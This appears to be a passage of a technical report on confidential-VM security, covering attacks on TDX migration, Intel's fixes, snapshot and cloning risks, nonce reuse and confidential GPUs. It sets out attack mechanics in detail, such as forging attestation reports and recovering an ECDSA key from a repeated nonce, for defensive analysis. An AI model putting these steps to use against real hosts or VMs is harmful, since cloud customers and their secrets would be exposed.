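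A host can still evade timed checks by moving the TD back and forth between a weaker host and a better one. The host carries the TD's network traffic, so it may be able to recognise when a challenge arrives, even if it cannot read the challenge. A short deadline for the answer makes evasion harder but does not rule it out, because the hypervisor could copy most of the TD's memory to the better host in advance, leaving a blackout of perhaps a fraction of a second. Only the migration policy can prevent this, by forbidding moves to weaker hosts.

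The relying party can also check the TD before each key release. This suits workloads that need their secrets gradually, such as a TD that processes several datasets with separate keys. Each decision then uses the most recent evidence possible, and a TD on an unacceptable host gets no more keys. However, the relying party does not check the TD between releases, and the TD can move immediately after a successful check, taking with it the private key that decrypts the secret.

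| Trigger | Depends on the host's honesty | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the host | Entirely | Any move the host conceals |
| Sealing-key test in the TD | Much less | Short visits between tests |
| Timed checks | Partly | Moves between checks, including back-and-forth moves |
| Check before each key release | Partly | Moves when the TD is not requesting a key |

These methods work better together. A relying party could check before every release and at irregular intervals between releases, and check early when the host sends a notice. Given the timeline, it should also request new reports as soon as Intel or AMD discloses a flaw, before an update or another move removes the evidence.

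### Why a new check cannot recall a secret

After a failed check, the relying party can withhold further secrets and ask the TD to erase any it already has. However, if the host has a flaw that exposes memory, an attacker may have copied those secrets before the check, and erasing them from the TD does not remove the attacker's copy.

The relying party's remaining options depend on the kind of secret. If it is a database password, the database's owner can change it. If it is a disk encryption key, the customer can re-encrypt the disk under a new key, but the host may have kept a copy of the old disk that the old key still opens. If it is the weights of an AI model, no change can stop someone who has copied them from using them.

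Short-lived credentials limit the damage. If a credential expires after an hour and the relying party checks the TD before each renewal, a stolen copy works for at most an hour. The customer can also keep some secrets out of the TD entirely. A signing key, for example, can stay in a separate service that signs documents at the TD's request. If the TD later fails a check, the service can refuse further requests, and an attacker who has read the TD's memory still does not have the key.

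## Flaws found in TDX migration and their repair

Two teams, one from Microsoft and one from Google, have each worked with Intel to examine the code that migrates TDs. They found flaws that would have let a hostile host forge a TD's attestation report, replace its migration TD without the customer noticing, or read its memory after the customer had attested it. Intel has fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities, but one fix protects only relying parties that check the right fields of the attestation report.

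### Two joint reviews

Google's first review of TDX covered pre-release code for version 1.0, which did not support migration. Google Project Zero (2023) reported ten vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before releasing products with TDX. Version 1.5 added migration and partitioning, which lets a TD run other VMs inside itself. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines of code added since version 1.0. Of these, 8,034 define TD metadata, processor feature settings and the state tables that migration needs. The new code is part of the TCB of every TD on a host, including those that never migrate.

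*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes the first joint review of TDX 1.5. The review took place before Intel released that version, according to Bryant's *Intel and Microsoft joint security review of Intel TDX 1.5*. Google later reviewed code that was already in production, and Valamehr's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (2026) gives Intel's account of that review.

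| | Microsoft and Intel | Google and Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| Duration | Four months, ending in a two-week hackathon | Five months in 2025 |
| New features examined | Migration, partitioning and in-place updates | Migration and partitioning |
| Test environment | An emulator written by Microsoft | A server with TDX hardware |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 6, from 29 attack vectors | 5 |
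| Other findings | 15 recommendations | 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

Google's team mainly read the code and ran its own testing tools, with AI assistance from Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. Conventional tools for analysing source code found little.

Four of Microsoft's vulnerabilities concern migration, and so do three of Google's. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw, though three of Microsoft's share one:

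| Flaw | Identifier | Severity score | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged attestation report | CVE-2023-47855 | 6.0 | Microsoft |
| Migration TD replaced after attestation | CVE-2023-47855 | 6.0 | Microsoft |
| Hash not updated after rebinding | CVE-2023-47855 | 6.0 | Microsoft |
| Missing checks on imported values | CVE-2023-45745 | 7.9 | Microsoft |
| Protected TD becomes debuggable | CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Google |
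| Out-of-bounds read of imported metadata | CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Google |
| Speculative read while binding a migration TD | CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Google |

The CVSS scores, which run from 0 to 10, understate the danger to confidential VMs. CVSS gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs privileged access to the host. This makes sense for ordinary software, but TDX is supposed to stop attackers who have that access. Without the reduction, CVE-2025-30513 would score 9.0.

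### A genuine signature on a false report

The report could be forged because it was only as reliable as the migration TD that it was supposed to help the customer judge. A customer uses the hash in a TD's report to decide whether to trust the migration TD. In the original design, the contents of that report moved with the TD, encrypted under a session key that the migration TD could read.

A hostile host could exploit this by running its own TD and migration TD. Since it controlled the migration TD, it could obtain the session key and change the TD's launch measurement in transit to match that of a customer's TD. The TDX module would then report the false measurement, the signature would verify against Intel's certificates, and the relying party would release its secrets to the host's software. The host did not need a second server, because it could export and import the TD on the same one.

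Hania and colleagues also describe a version of the attack in which the host is honest. The attacker is another customer of the same cloud who has broken into a machine that relays the encrypted TD across the provider's network.

Forbidding migration did not protect customers, because the TDX module checked that a TD was migratable when exporting it but not when importing it. An attacker forging a TD could therefore clear the MIGRATABLE bit along with the other changes and imitate a non-migratable TD.

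Intel changed TDX so that SERVTD_HASH, the hash that identifies the migration TD, no longer travels with the TD being moved. After a move, the hash therefore always describes the migration TD on the destination. A malicious migration TD there can be detected by its hash, and an honest one will not exchange keys with a malicious counterpart on the source. Intel also changed the TDX module to reject the import of any TD whose MIGRATABLE bit is clear.

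Even with these changes, the relying party still has to check the TD's report. If it rejects reports with the MIGRATABLE bit set, it should be safe from this forgery, because a TD without that bit cannot have been imported. If it accepts migratable TDs, it also has to compare SERVTD_HASH with a value it trusts. Otherwise, it can still accept a forged launch measurement, even on a fully updated platform.

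### Replacing the migration TD after the check

Two further flaws arose from instance binding, which let a host reconnect a migration TD to a TD it had served before. The migration TD's hash changes whenever something new is recorded in its run-time registers, so instance binding recognised the migration TD by a unique identifier instead.

Intel's design assumed that nobody could change a migration TD's identifier. But a migration TD is also a TD, so a host could migrate one and alter its identifier in transit, just as it could alter a launch measurement. A hostile host could give its own migration TD the identifier of the legitimate one and bind it to a customer's TD that was already running with secrets in memory. The host could then migrate the customer's TD using keys it controlled, and read or change the contents.

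The other flaw would have kept a fresh attestation report from revealing the substitution. During instance binding, the module updated its internal record of the migration TD's hash but not the SERVTD_HASH field in the customer's TD, so the report kept showing the migration TD that the customer had originally approved. Even without a forged identifier, if a legitimate migration TD loaded software that the customer would have rejected, its own registers would record the change but the customer's report would not.

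Intel fixed both flaws by removing instance binding. The newer rebinding functions require a service TD's approval, and the extended structure, SERVTD_EXT, can show that a service TD was replaced.

### Values imported without enough checking

The MAC on a migration bundle shows only that whoever created the bundle had the session key, not that an honest TDX module created it. An attacker who runs both a throwaway TD and its migration TD has the key, and so can create a bundle with arbitrary contents and a valid MAC. The importing module therefore has to treat the contents as untrusted, but it failed to do so in several places.

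CVE-2023-45745 covers values that the module imported without checking that they were valid. In the example Hania and colleagues give, a partitioned TD's state includes a number from 0 to 3 that identifies its current VM. The module uses this number as a table index, but it accepted numbers above 3, so it could access memory outside the table. This could corrupt the module's own memory, on which every TD on the host depends. Intel added the missing checks.

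Published records differ on which version contains this repair. Hania and colleagues list an early build of version 1.5 for fifth-generation Xeon processors. OSV's *CVE-2023-45745* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives 1.5.05.46.698. The hardware manufacturer GIGABYTE also gives 1.5.05.46.698 for both 2023 CVE identifiers, so this later version is the safer minimum.

CVE-2025-32007 is an arithmetic error. As the module works through a list of imported values, it keeps count of the bytes that remain. In some cases it subtracted 8 without checking that 8 were left. The count cannot be negative, so subtracting 8 from 0 gives 4,294,967,288, and the module would keep reading past the end of the list. Other limits kept the overrun to 8 KB.

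Those 8 KB came from the module's working memory, so the flaw did not directly expose a customer's TD. But they could reveal where the module's code and data were, and a secret value the module uses to detect memory corruption. Both would help an attacker exploit another flaw. Intel's fix performs the faulty step once, before the module loops through the values.

Swidowski and colleagues found a similar error that did not receive a CVE number. The module checked that a list did not exceed its maximum length, but failed to check that it was long enough to contain its own 8-byte header. Intel also fixed this error, but did not count it as a vulnerability because it exposed limited data and weakened defences that Intel regards as secondary.

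Another bug let a bundle omit values that the module required. The omitted fields kept their initial value of zero, which in at least two cases could shut down the TDX module and so affect every TD on the host. Intel did not classify this bug as a vulnerability either, because TDX does not promise availability, but planned to fix it in a later release.

The speculative read, CVE-2025-27940, occurred in the functions that bind a migration TD. Processors often execute instructions before an earlier check has finished and discard the results if the check fails, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. When a host called one of these functions, the processor could read beyond the relevant table before the module rejected the request, and a hostile hypervisor might have inferred some of the data from those traces. Intel added an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check.

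### How a protected TD became debuggable

CVE-2025-30513 put customers at risk even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. In the scenario Swidowski and colleagues describe, the source host and the migration TD are trustworthy, debugging is off, and the customer has attested the TD before giving it confidential data. Only the destination's hypervisor is hostile. The migration TDs do not block the move, because the destination's hardware, firmware and TDX module are all genuine.

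A TD can get its settings in two ways. When a host creates a new TD, the hypervisor supplies the settings and can turn debugging on if the TD is not migratable. When a host imports a TD, the settings come from the source, and the module requires debugging to be off. Each TD should go through only one of these procedures, but both start from the same uninitialised state.

Importing the settings takes long enough that the module may stop partway to let the host deal with interrupts. The hypervisor then tells it to resume. Swidowski and colleagues identify four weaknesses that together made this pause dangerous:

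- The module did not mark the TD as being imported until it had all the settings, so during the pause it would still accept a command to initialise the TD in the ordinary way.
- It kept a record of the unfinished import, but the ordinary initialisation function did not consult that record.
- If ordinary initialisation failed, the changes it had already made stayed in place.
- When the import resumed, the module did not recheck the settings it had imported before the pause.

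A hostile hypervisor could therefore interleave the two procedures and turn on debugging after the module had confirmed that it was off. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a value changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

When debugging was on, the hypervisor could obtain the session key for decrypting data from the source and read the customer's memory as it arrived.

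The attack damaged the imported copy by setting its number of virtual processors to zero. An attacker could work around this damage by using the decrypted data to build another TD, with or without changes. They could also abort the migration and use stolen passwords or disk keys against the original. If the source and destination were the same server, a hostile host could start a migration without ever finishing it and keep reading the TD's memory while the TD ran.

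A host can start a migration at any point in a TD's life. An attacker could therefore wait until the customer had attested the TD and its secrets were in memory, according to a blog post by Google's researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*.

Re-attestation would not have helped, because the attack changed the settings of the imported copy and a fresh report from the original TD would still have shown that debugging was off. Before the fix, a stricter migration policy would not have helped either, because the latest production version of the TDX module had the flaw. The customer's only reliable protection was to refuse migratable TDs.

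Intel fixed the flaw by adding an intermediate state called START_IMPORT. The module now puts a TD into this state when an import begins and will not initialise it in the ordinary way while it remains there. The import can still be paused, but the hypervisor can then only resume or abandon it.

Changes left behind after a failed initialisation also caused a less serious bug, in which a TD could end up with invalid performance-monitoring settings. Swidowski and colleagues found no way to exploit it, and Intel planned to fix it later.

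### Fixed versions and how a customer can check for them

Intel supplied the corrected module between September and December 2025, before the flaws became public. On 10 February 2026, Intel (2026) published advisory INTEL-SA-01397, which covers the five vulnerabilities that Google found and a sixth that an Intel employee found. The sixth, CVE-2025-31944, could let a host deny service but not read data.

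Six months later, in advisory INTEL-SA-01436, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws that its own staff had found in the TDX module. The most serious, CVE-2026-20885, is an authentication error that could expose or alter protected data. The advisory does not indicate whether migration is involved. It covers module versions newer than those that fixed the February flaws, so most hosts that had installed the earlier fix needed another update:

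| Processor | Affected in February | Fixed in | Affected in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th generation Xeon | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.24 | 1.5.28 and earlier |
| Xeon 6 with E-cores | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.25 | Not listed |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores | 2.0.12 and earlier | 2.0.14 | 2.0.16 and earlier |

A provider can install a new module without stopping its TDs if its hypervisor supports in-place updates. Otherwise it has to restart the server.

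The relying party's verification software may not reject the old versions. Verifiers download data from Intel that defines which SVNs are up to date. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, data reflecting the February fixes has been available since 10 February 2026, but only to verifiers that request the "early" version. This data becomes the default on 10 February 2027.

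Until then, the default data reflects an earlier round of fixes, which required module version 1.5.16 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors. A verifier that uses the default data may therefore accept a module with CVE-2025-30513 as up to date for a year after the flaw's disclosure. The delay gives providers time to update their servers, but a customer with valuable secrets should request the early data.

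Google's report advised customers to check in the attestation report that migration is disabled until the fix is fully deployed. On the day of the disclosure, a notice in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* said that Google had already updated its servers and that customers did not need to do anything. The two statements are compatible because the advice applies to TDX on any cloud. Unlike Google's February 2025 bulletin about an AMD flaw, however, the notice does not give the minimum version that customers should look for, so a customer who wants to verify the update has to find the version in Intel's documents.

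A migratable TD may still be at risk on an updated host, because the flaw is in the import code and the risk therefore depends on the destination's module. For this reason, Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to keep reviewing the migration policy, including its minimum SVN, after the fix.

### What the reviews leave open

Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its confidential VM customers. This is reassuring about outside attackers who might have broken into Google's hosts, but less so about a dishonest operator, who controls the host's records. The finding covers only Google's customers. Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud also use TDX, according to CRN's *Intel*, a trade press article about the review.

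The larger gap in these reviews is the migration TD. Google's team did not review Intel's *MigTD* because it "wasn't considered ready". The Microsoft review covered the TDX module and the two programs that load it, but does not list the migration TD among its components. The repair for forged reports depends on an honest migration TD refusing a malicious counterpart. If the honest TD's authentication code has a bug, the updated TDX module may again import false measurements, this time under a SERVTD_HASH that the customer trusts.

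Neither team reviewed the source code of MCHECK, the Intel firmware that checks a server's configuration before TDX starts. Microsoft's team left it out of scope, and Google's did not have the code. Google's team also excluded attacks that infer a TD's activity from its pattern of memory accesses.

MIG NRX, the proposed replacement for the migration TD, is newer than both reviews. Intel published the draft in November 2025, after Google's team had finished its assessment.

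## Snapshots, rollback and cloned machines

A host that stores a copy of a confidential VM can use it more than once. The possible damage depends on what the copy contains.

A disk snapshot contains only the VM's storage. The host can take one at any time without the VM noticing, because the disk lies outside the protected memory. Encryption hides the contents, but an old copy of the disk still decrypts correctly, since it was valid when the VM wrote it.

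A memory snapshot also contains the VM's running programs, its registers and every secret in its memory. The host cannot make a usable snapshot alone because the memory keys never leave the chip. The host needs help from the TDX module, from AMD's firmware and a migration agent, or from software inside the VM.

Clones made from disk snapshots also differ from those made from memory snapshots. With a disk snapshot, the host can launch the same VM image again and attach the copied disk. This clone starts with fresh memory and has to obtain its secrets again. A memory clone resumes from the point where the snapshot was taken and already has the original's secrets.

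### Why a stored image defeats TDX's safeguard

Intel's migration specification excludes stored images. A host could make one before the destination was running, load it after the source had shut down, and keep it indefinitely.

Live migration prevents duplicates because the two TDX modules involved can each send the other an authenticated confirmation that it will not run the TD. When a host saves an image to storage, no destination module is involved to send that confirmation. The source module could permanently stop the original, but this would not limit the image to one use. Two servers could load it a month apart, and neither module would detect the other's copy. To prevent this, every module that might load the image would need access to a shared, permanent record of the images already used.

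A hostile host can record all the encrypted data from a live migration, but it cannot import the recording later because the next session uses new keys. A stored image, however, needs a key that lasts as long as the image does, so someone has to keep that key and decide who may use it. The migration TD also cannot check a destination that the provider has not chosen yet, and researchers may find flaws in approved firmware while the image is in storage.

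Intel's suggested alternative, in which the TD restores its own hibernation image, does not remove the danger. The TD would encrypt its memory and write it to disk, where the host could copy it. If the host started the TD twice and both copies obtained the decryption key, the result would be two clones with identical memory. Hibernation is therefore safe only if something outside the host ensures that no image can be opened more than once.

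### What SEV-SNP allows

The migration functions in AMD's firmware specification also appear to allow snapshots, which the specification does not describe. The hypervisor would have the firmware swap out the VM's memory and would save the encrypted pages as ordinary files. The migration agent would export and store the VM's context, which contains the key to those pages. AMD expects the agent to send the context to "a trusted location" and gives an agent on a new machine only as an example, so a storage server could qualify. The agent could then import the context on the original host to let the VM continue.

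The agent could import the stored context again months later, or on several servers. The firmware checks that the receiving context is unused and that the incoming one contains a valid root for the metadata tree, which authenticates the memory pages. An unmodified saved context would pass these checks every time. When the firmware restores a page, it marks the metadata entry as used, but this changes only the restored VM's copy of the tree, so the saved files would still work for another VM.

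Whether clones can exist therefore depends on the agent. An honest agent could refuse to store contexts, or delete each one after a single import. If the customer's policy forbids an agent, the host needs help from software at the VM's highest privilege level to export the context.

Clones restored through an agent should at least have different report IDs, because the firmware generates a new random ID during each import. However, the specification is inconsistent, because its table of context fields lists the report ID among those that migrate.

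### Repeated random numbers

The danger of restoring a VM more than once was known before confidential VMs existed. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed that reusing a VM snapshot could cause a catastrophic loss of security in the encrypted connections of programs such as the Apache web server, even if their long-term keys were good. A software random number generator computes its output from a state in memory, and every copy resumed from a snapshot starts with the same state.

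Linux's own random number generator had the same weakness. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which it produced identical bits each time a VM resumed from the same snapshot.

Repetition matters because many cryptographic methods need a nonce, a number that must not occur twice under the same key. AES-GCM encrypts a message by combining it with a keystream, using the XOR operation. The keystream depends only on the key K and the nonce N. If two clones encrypt different messages P₁ and P₂ with the same key and nonce, the ciphertexts are:

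C₁ = P₁ ⊕ keystream(K, N)

C₂ = P₂ ⊕ keystream(K, N)

XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Anyone who knows one message can therefore work out the other, up to the length of the shorter one. The two authentication tags also give an equation for AES-GCM's secret authentication key. An attacker who solves it can forge messages under the repeated nonce and under any other nonce for which they have seen a valid message.

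Cloning could cause nonce reuse in SEV-SNP's own messages. A VM and the firmware communicate using AES-GCM, and the exported context includes both the message keys and the message counters. Two memory clones would therefore continue with the same keys and the same next message number. If the firmware builds its nonces from the message number alone, and one clone requests an attestation report while the other requests a derived key, perhaps to open its disk, the two replies would use the same keystream.

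In the format AMD specifies, the 32-byte derived key occupies the same position in its reply as the first 32 bytes of the attestation report do in the other. Those bytes contain the report's version, the VM's security version, its policy and an identifier supplied at launch. The host can learn all of them by requesting a report on the VM itself. It could then calculate:

derived key = (key reply ⊕ report reply) ⊕ start of report

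with each reply starting at that position. A malicious agent would not need this trick, because it already has the message keys. The risk comes from an honest agent that treats restoring several copies as a harmless feature.

Digital signatures can fail even more badly. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer computes s from the message's hash z, the private key d and a secret nonce k:

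s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here n is the order of the group, a fixed public number, and r depends only on k. If two clones use the same k for different messages, r is the same in both signatures. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / k (mod n)

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) (mod n)

The attacker then puts k back into either signature to find the private key:

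d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r (mod n)

Suppose n = 23, r = 9, z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 10, with signatures s₁ = 18 and s₂ = 10. Then k = −6/8 = 5 modulo 23, and d = (18·5 − 4)/9 = 7. Real values are far longer, but a computer can still do the calculation easily, so two such signatures are enough to impersonate the VM.

Some ECDSA libraries prevent this by computing k from the private key and the message, so different messages give different nonces. Ristenpart and Yilek proposed hedging, a broader approach that reduces the damage when random numbers repeat. Neither approach helps a program that uses a counter as its nonce. If a snapshot captures an open encrypted connection, both clones have its key and its next counter value, however good their random numbers are.

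### Why the host's generation identifier is not enough

The hypervisor gives a VM a generation identifier, which it is supposed to change whenever it clones the VM or restores an earlier state. *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* explains that when the hypervisor signals a change, a Linux driver called vmgenid passes the new identifier to the random number generator, which mixes it into its state and generates new keys. QEMU, Hyper-V and VMware support this mechanism.

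The identifier does not have to be secret. If two clones share a secret generator state, mixing in different public values makes their outputs diverge. For a short time after a restore, a clone may still produce old random numbers, because it starts running before the generator has processed the new identifier.

The mechanism works only if the host is honest. A hostile host can give both clones the same identifier, or restore a VM without signalling a change. A VM cannot detect either from the identifier, because the host controls where it comes from. A confidential VM can treat a changed identifier as a hint that it was cloned or restored, but it cannot conclude from an unchanged one that it is the only copy.

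Even after the kernel reseeds, a program that keeps its own random generator or has already chosen a nonce can carry on as before, because Donenfeld, who wrote the Linux driver, deliberately left notifying applications out of the original patches. In March 2022 he proposed a separate identifier that programs could monitor for changes. This would help with snapshots under an honest hypervisor, but it would still depend on the hypervisor's signal.

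The processor is a better source of random numbers. Its RDRAND and RDSEED instructions give a confidential VM hardware random numbers that the host cannot influence, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023). A program that uses them for every new secret will get different values in each clone, without having to detect the cloning. This is somewhat slower and may require changes to cryptographic libraries. It also doesn't help if the program draws a number just before the snapshot and uses it just afterwards.

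### Duplicate identities and lost updates

Besides random numbers, memory clones share the private key that identifies the VM to its clients, so a client cannot tell which clone it has reached. If a service gives the VM a one-time token, both clones can try to use it. The service can reject the second attempt if it keeps its own record of used tokens. But if the VM keeps the record, each clone can accept the same token once.

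Rollback can undo a security decision even when only one VM is running. Suppose an administrator adds a stolen certificate to a revocation list on the VM's disk. If the host restores the disk from the day before, the VM will accept the certificate again.

Counters are equally vulnerable. Consider a VM that locks an account after five wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who can restore the disk after every five guesses needs at most 2,000 rounds to try all 10,000 PINs, which takes about five and a half hours at ten seconds per round. Encrypting the disk does not prevent the attack, because the attacker never has to read or alter the count.

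### Why a clone can pass attestation

The launch measurement identifies what the host loaded, not which copy is running. A relaunched clone can create its own key pair and obtain a genuine report with the expected measurement. If the relying party sends the secret to every VM that passes this check, the clone receives it too.

A memory clone already has the secret, and it can still pass any later check.

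The measurement is also of little use for detecting rollback. On SEV-SNP it typically covers only the virtual firmware, as Eisoldt and colleagues found, so a VM started with last month's disk has the same measurement as one started with today's. TDX's run-time registers may reveal a rollback if the old disk contains older software that the TD measures, but not if the rollback affects only unmeasured data, such as account balances or a revocation list.

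### Evidence from SGX

No published study appears to examine attacks that clone TDX or SEV-SNP machines. The closest evidence comes from Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect part of a program (an enclave) rather than a whole VM.

SGX prevents a host from copying an enclave's running memory, but the host can start the same enclave several times on one machine. Each copy has the same measurement and can derive the same sealing key, so any copy can read a secret that another stores under that key. A copy on a different machine cannot read it, because the key also depends on the processor.

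Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven had no protection against cloning or rollback. The other three used monotonic counters, which can only go up, and were protected against rollback but not cloning. Seven of the vulnerable applications stored no state, so there was nothing to roll back, but a host could still clone them.

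The attacks took three forms:

| Application | What the host does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Database held in memory | Sends different users to different clones | Users see conflicting versions of the data |
| Application that saves its state | Has several clones save valid states | The host can choose which one to load after a restart |
| Privacy proxy | Divides users among clones | Each user is hidden in a smaller crowd |

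Databases and key-value stores were the most vulnerable category, with 9 of 14 affected. The study did not count attacks that only interrupt a service. It relied mainly on published designs and source code, and many of the applications were research projects, so its figure of roughly 20% is not an estimate for commercial software.

An earlier paper from the same project, *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023), shows why counters are insufficient. A host can start two clones from the same valid state and give them different inputs. In a payment application, for example, each clone could spend the same balance. The clones must be running at the same time. If the host starts the second clone after the first has saved its changes, the counter forces the second to load the latest state, and no fork occurs. Other researchers had suggested counters to fix a rollback flaw in BI-SGX,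 an open-source application, but *No Forking Way* shows that cloning still worked against the repaired version.

SEV-SNP shares part of this weakness. A VM can request a key derived from the chip's signing key. The firmware mixes in several values, including data the host supplied at launch and, if the VM asks, the launch measurement. None of the listed values is unique to one running VM. If the host repeats the launch settings, a clone relaunched on the same chip could therefore obtain the same key and decrypt the original's stored data.

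A key derived from the VM root key avoids this, as long as each launch gets a different root key. It does not protect against a memory clone, because the root key is part of the exported context.

### What the defences cost and where they fail

Forbidding migration removes the easiest route to a memory clone. The customer can require a TDX report in which the MIGRATABLE bit is clear, or an SEV-SNP policy that does not allow a migration agent, and can leave self-export and hibernation out of the VM's software. The provider then has to shut the VM down for maintenance that it could otherwise have avoided by moving it. The host can still copy disks and launch the image again, so the customer needs other defences too:

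| Defence | Disk rollback | Relaunched clone | Memory clone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh keys after a restore | No | No | Only if the VM learns of the restore | New certificates and connections |
| External counter | Yes, for state tied to the counter | Partly | Partly | A network request for each save |
| One-time key release | Only across restarts | Yes | No | Approval for every restart |
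| Instance registration | No | Yes | Detects it, if clients also check | A service that must stay available |
| Virtual TPM without saved state | Only for the TPM's own state | Makes it distinguishable | No | Loss of TPM secrets at every restart |

Fresh keys work well after a planned restore. The VM discards its old key pair and connections, creates new ones using the processor's random numbers, and attests again. The customer also has to revoke the old certificate, or another clone can keep using it. However, the VM must know it has been restored, and a hostile host will not notify it. New keys also don't protect a password or an AI model that the other clone already has in memory.

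A VM can recognise old state by using a counter outside the host's control. Each time the VM saves its state, it increases the counter and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it accepts only a state whose stored value matches the counter.

If two clones start when the counter is 7, the saved state that each one loads will match the counter. If the service adds one on request, the clones can save conflicting states as 8 and 9, and the host can later load the one numbered 9. A safer service would accept only a request to change 7 to 8, so the slower clone would fail when it next tried to save. Until then, it could still give clients answers based on old data. To prevent that, the VM would have to check the counter before every important reply.

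Waiting for each of these requests limits how often a VM can save. With a hypothetical round trip of 5 milliseconds, the limit is 200 saves per second. The VM can group several changes into one save, but then it has to delay its replies until the save succeeds.

The counter must also be stored somewhere trustworthy. According to Briongos and colleagues, hardware counters are not available to SGX applications in the cloud. The ROTE and NARRATOR systems instead use groups of enclaves on different machines, but a host could clone such a group while it is starting up. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, and NARRATOR relies on a blockchain. A customer who runs the counter service elsewhere avoids the start-up problem but must keep the service available and protect its records from rollback.

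One-time key release is meant to block relaunched clones. The customer's key service gives the disk key to one VM, records the release and refuses later requests. An ordinary crash therefore also locks out the legitimate VM until the customer approves a restart. Automatic approval would avoid the wait, but it would also let a hostile host stage a crash and launch a clone. One-time release doesn't stop the host from giving a running VM old disk blocks, nor does it stop a memory clone that already has the key.

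This defence works best for hibernation. The VM can encrypt each saved image under a new key, leave the key with the service and erase its own copy. The service then releases the key once and deletes it. If the server crashes after the release but before the VM has resumed, the image is lost. Intel accepts a similar risk between the start token and the commit.

With instance registration, a service allows only one active VM for each job. A relaunched clone has a new key pair, so the service can recognise it as new and refuse it. On SEV-SNP, the service could also record the report ID, but it would need to know about legitimate moves because they change the ID too.

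Memory clones have the same key pair, so the service needs a changing value to detect them. It could give the VM a random token that the VM must exchange for a new one every minute. After one clone exchanges the token, the other will present the old one, and the service will detect the conflict. The service cannot tell which copy is the original, so the safest response is to suspend both.

The VM must set up a new encrypted connection for each exchange, using random numbers taken directly from the processor. If the clones shared a connection's keys, the host could deliver the same reply to both, giving both the new token. The host can also block one clone from reaching the service, so clients must check that the VM they are using has a current registration. This adds work for clients and makes every connection depend on the service.

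CloneBuster, which Briongos, Soriente and colleagues built for SGX, detects cloned enclaves without an outside service. Enclaves running the same code use the same part of the processor's cache, and each monitors it for signs of another copy. In tests, CloneBuster's F1 score, which reflects both missed clones and false alarms, reached 0.999 out of 1. It slowed applications by at most 4% and added about 800 lines of code. But it detects only clones on the same machine. That suits SGX, whose sealed data cannot move to another machine, but clones of a VM can run on different servers.

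A virtual trusted platform module (TPM) that saves no state is another way to identify a running VM. A TPM stores keys and software measurements, and a virtual TPM does this in software. Most virtual TPMs keep their state in a file, which the host might copy or roll back. Narayanan and colleagues instead run theirs inside the confidential VM, at its highest privilege level, and give it new keys at every start. An SEV-SNP attestation report includes the hash of the TPM's public key, so a relying party can link the TPM to a genuine VM.

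This leaves the host no TPM file to restore, and it gives each relaunched clone a different TPM key. Keylime, the open-source attestation software that Narayanan and colleagues adapted, registers these keys, so a customer could build on it to enforce a limit of one active VM. However, the TPM cannot preserve secrets across restarts, so the VM has to get its disk key from somewhere else each time. The TPM's private key is also in the VM's memory, so a memory snapshot would copy it.

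## Why an attached confidential GPU is hard to move

AI workloads usually need a GPU, a separate processor with its own memory. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that protects the data on them from the host. But TDX and SEV-SNP migration transfer only the VM's own memory and processor state, so everything on the GPU stays behind. NVIDIA does not support live migration in confidential mode, so a customer has to save the work, shut the VM down and start a new one on another server.

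### What the CPU-side transfer leaves out

Suppose a provider moves a VM's memory and virtual processors correctly to a server with an identical GPU. The VM still cannot carry on where it stopped:

| State | Location | After the CPU side moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, caches and training data | GPU memory | Still on the old GPU |
| Running kernels (GPU programs) and queued work | GPU | Lost unless they finish first |
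| The driver's records of GPU memory and tasks | VM memory | Moved, but they describe the old GPU |
| Session keys and message counters | Both ends of the connection | Missing from the new GPU |
| The GPU's identity | A private key in the chip | Cannot move |

Copying the session keys to the new GPU would be unsafe. The VM trusts those keys because only the GPU it attested has them. If a host could transfer them, it could substitute a GPU with vulnerable firmware, or software that imitates a GPU.

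The migration TDs' checks do not cover the GPU, so someone has to attest the new GPU and set up new session keys even if every check on the CPU side succeeded.

According to the release notes for NVIDIA's Trusted Computing Solutions (2025), the driver in full confidential mode rejects work from the VM on a new GPU until the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. A user can set the bit manually, and it is already set on a GPU in developer mode, so it doesn't prove that anyone has attested the GPU, and a relying party needs the attestation result itself.

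### Two ways to attach a device

By default, a TD's devices can access only the memory that the TD shares with the host. To send data to a GPU, the TD encrypts it and copies it into a bounce buffer, a staging area in shared memory. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

The extra copying and encryption take processor time. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, whose faster encryption helps most in systems that use bounce buffers. All the Hopper and Blackwell modes in NVIDIA's August 2025 release use bounce buffers.

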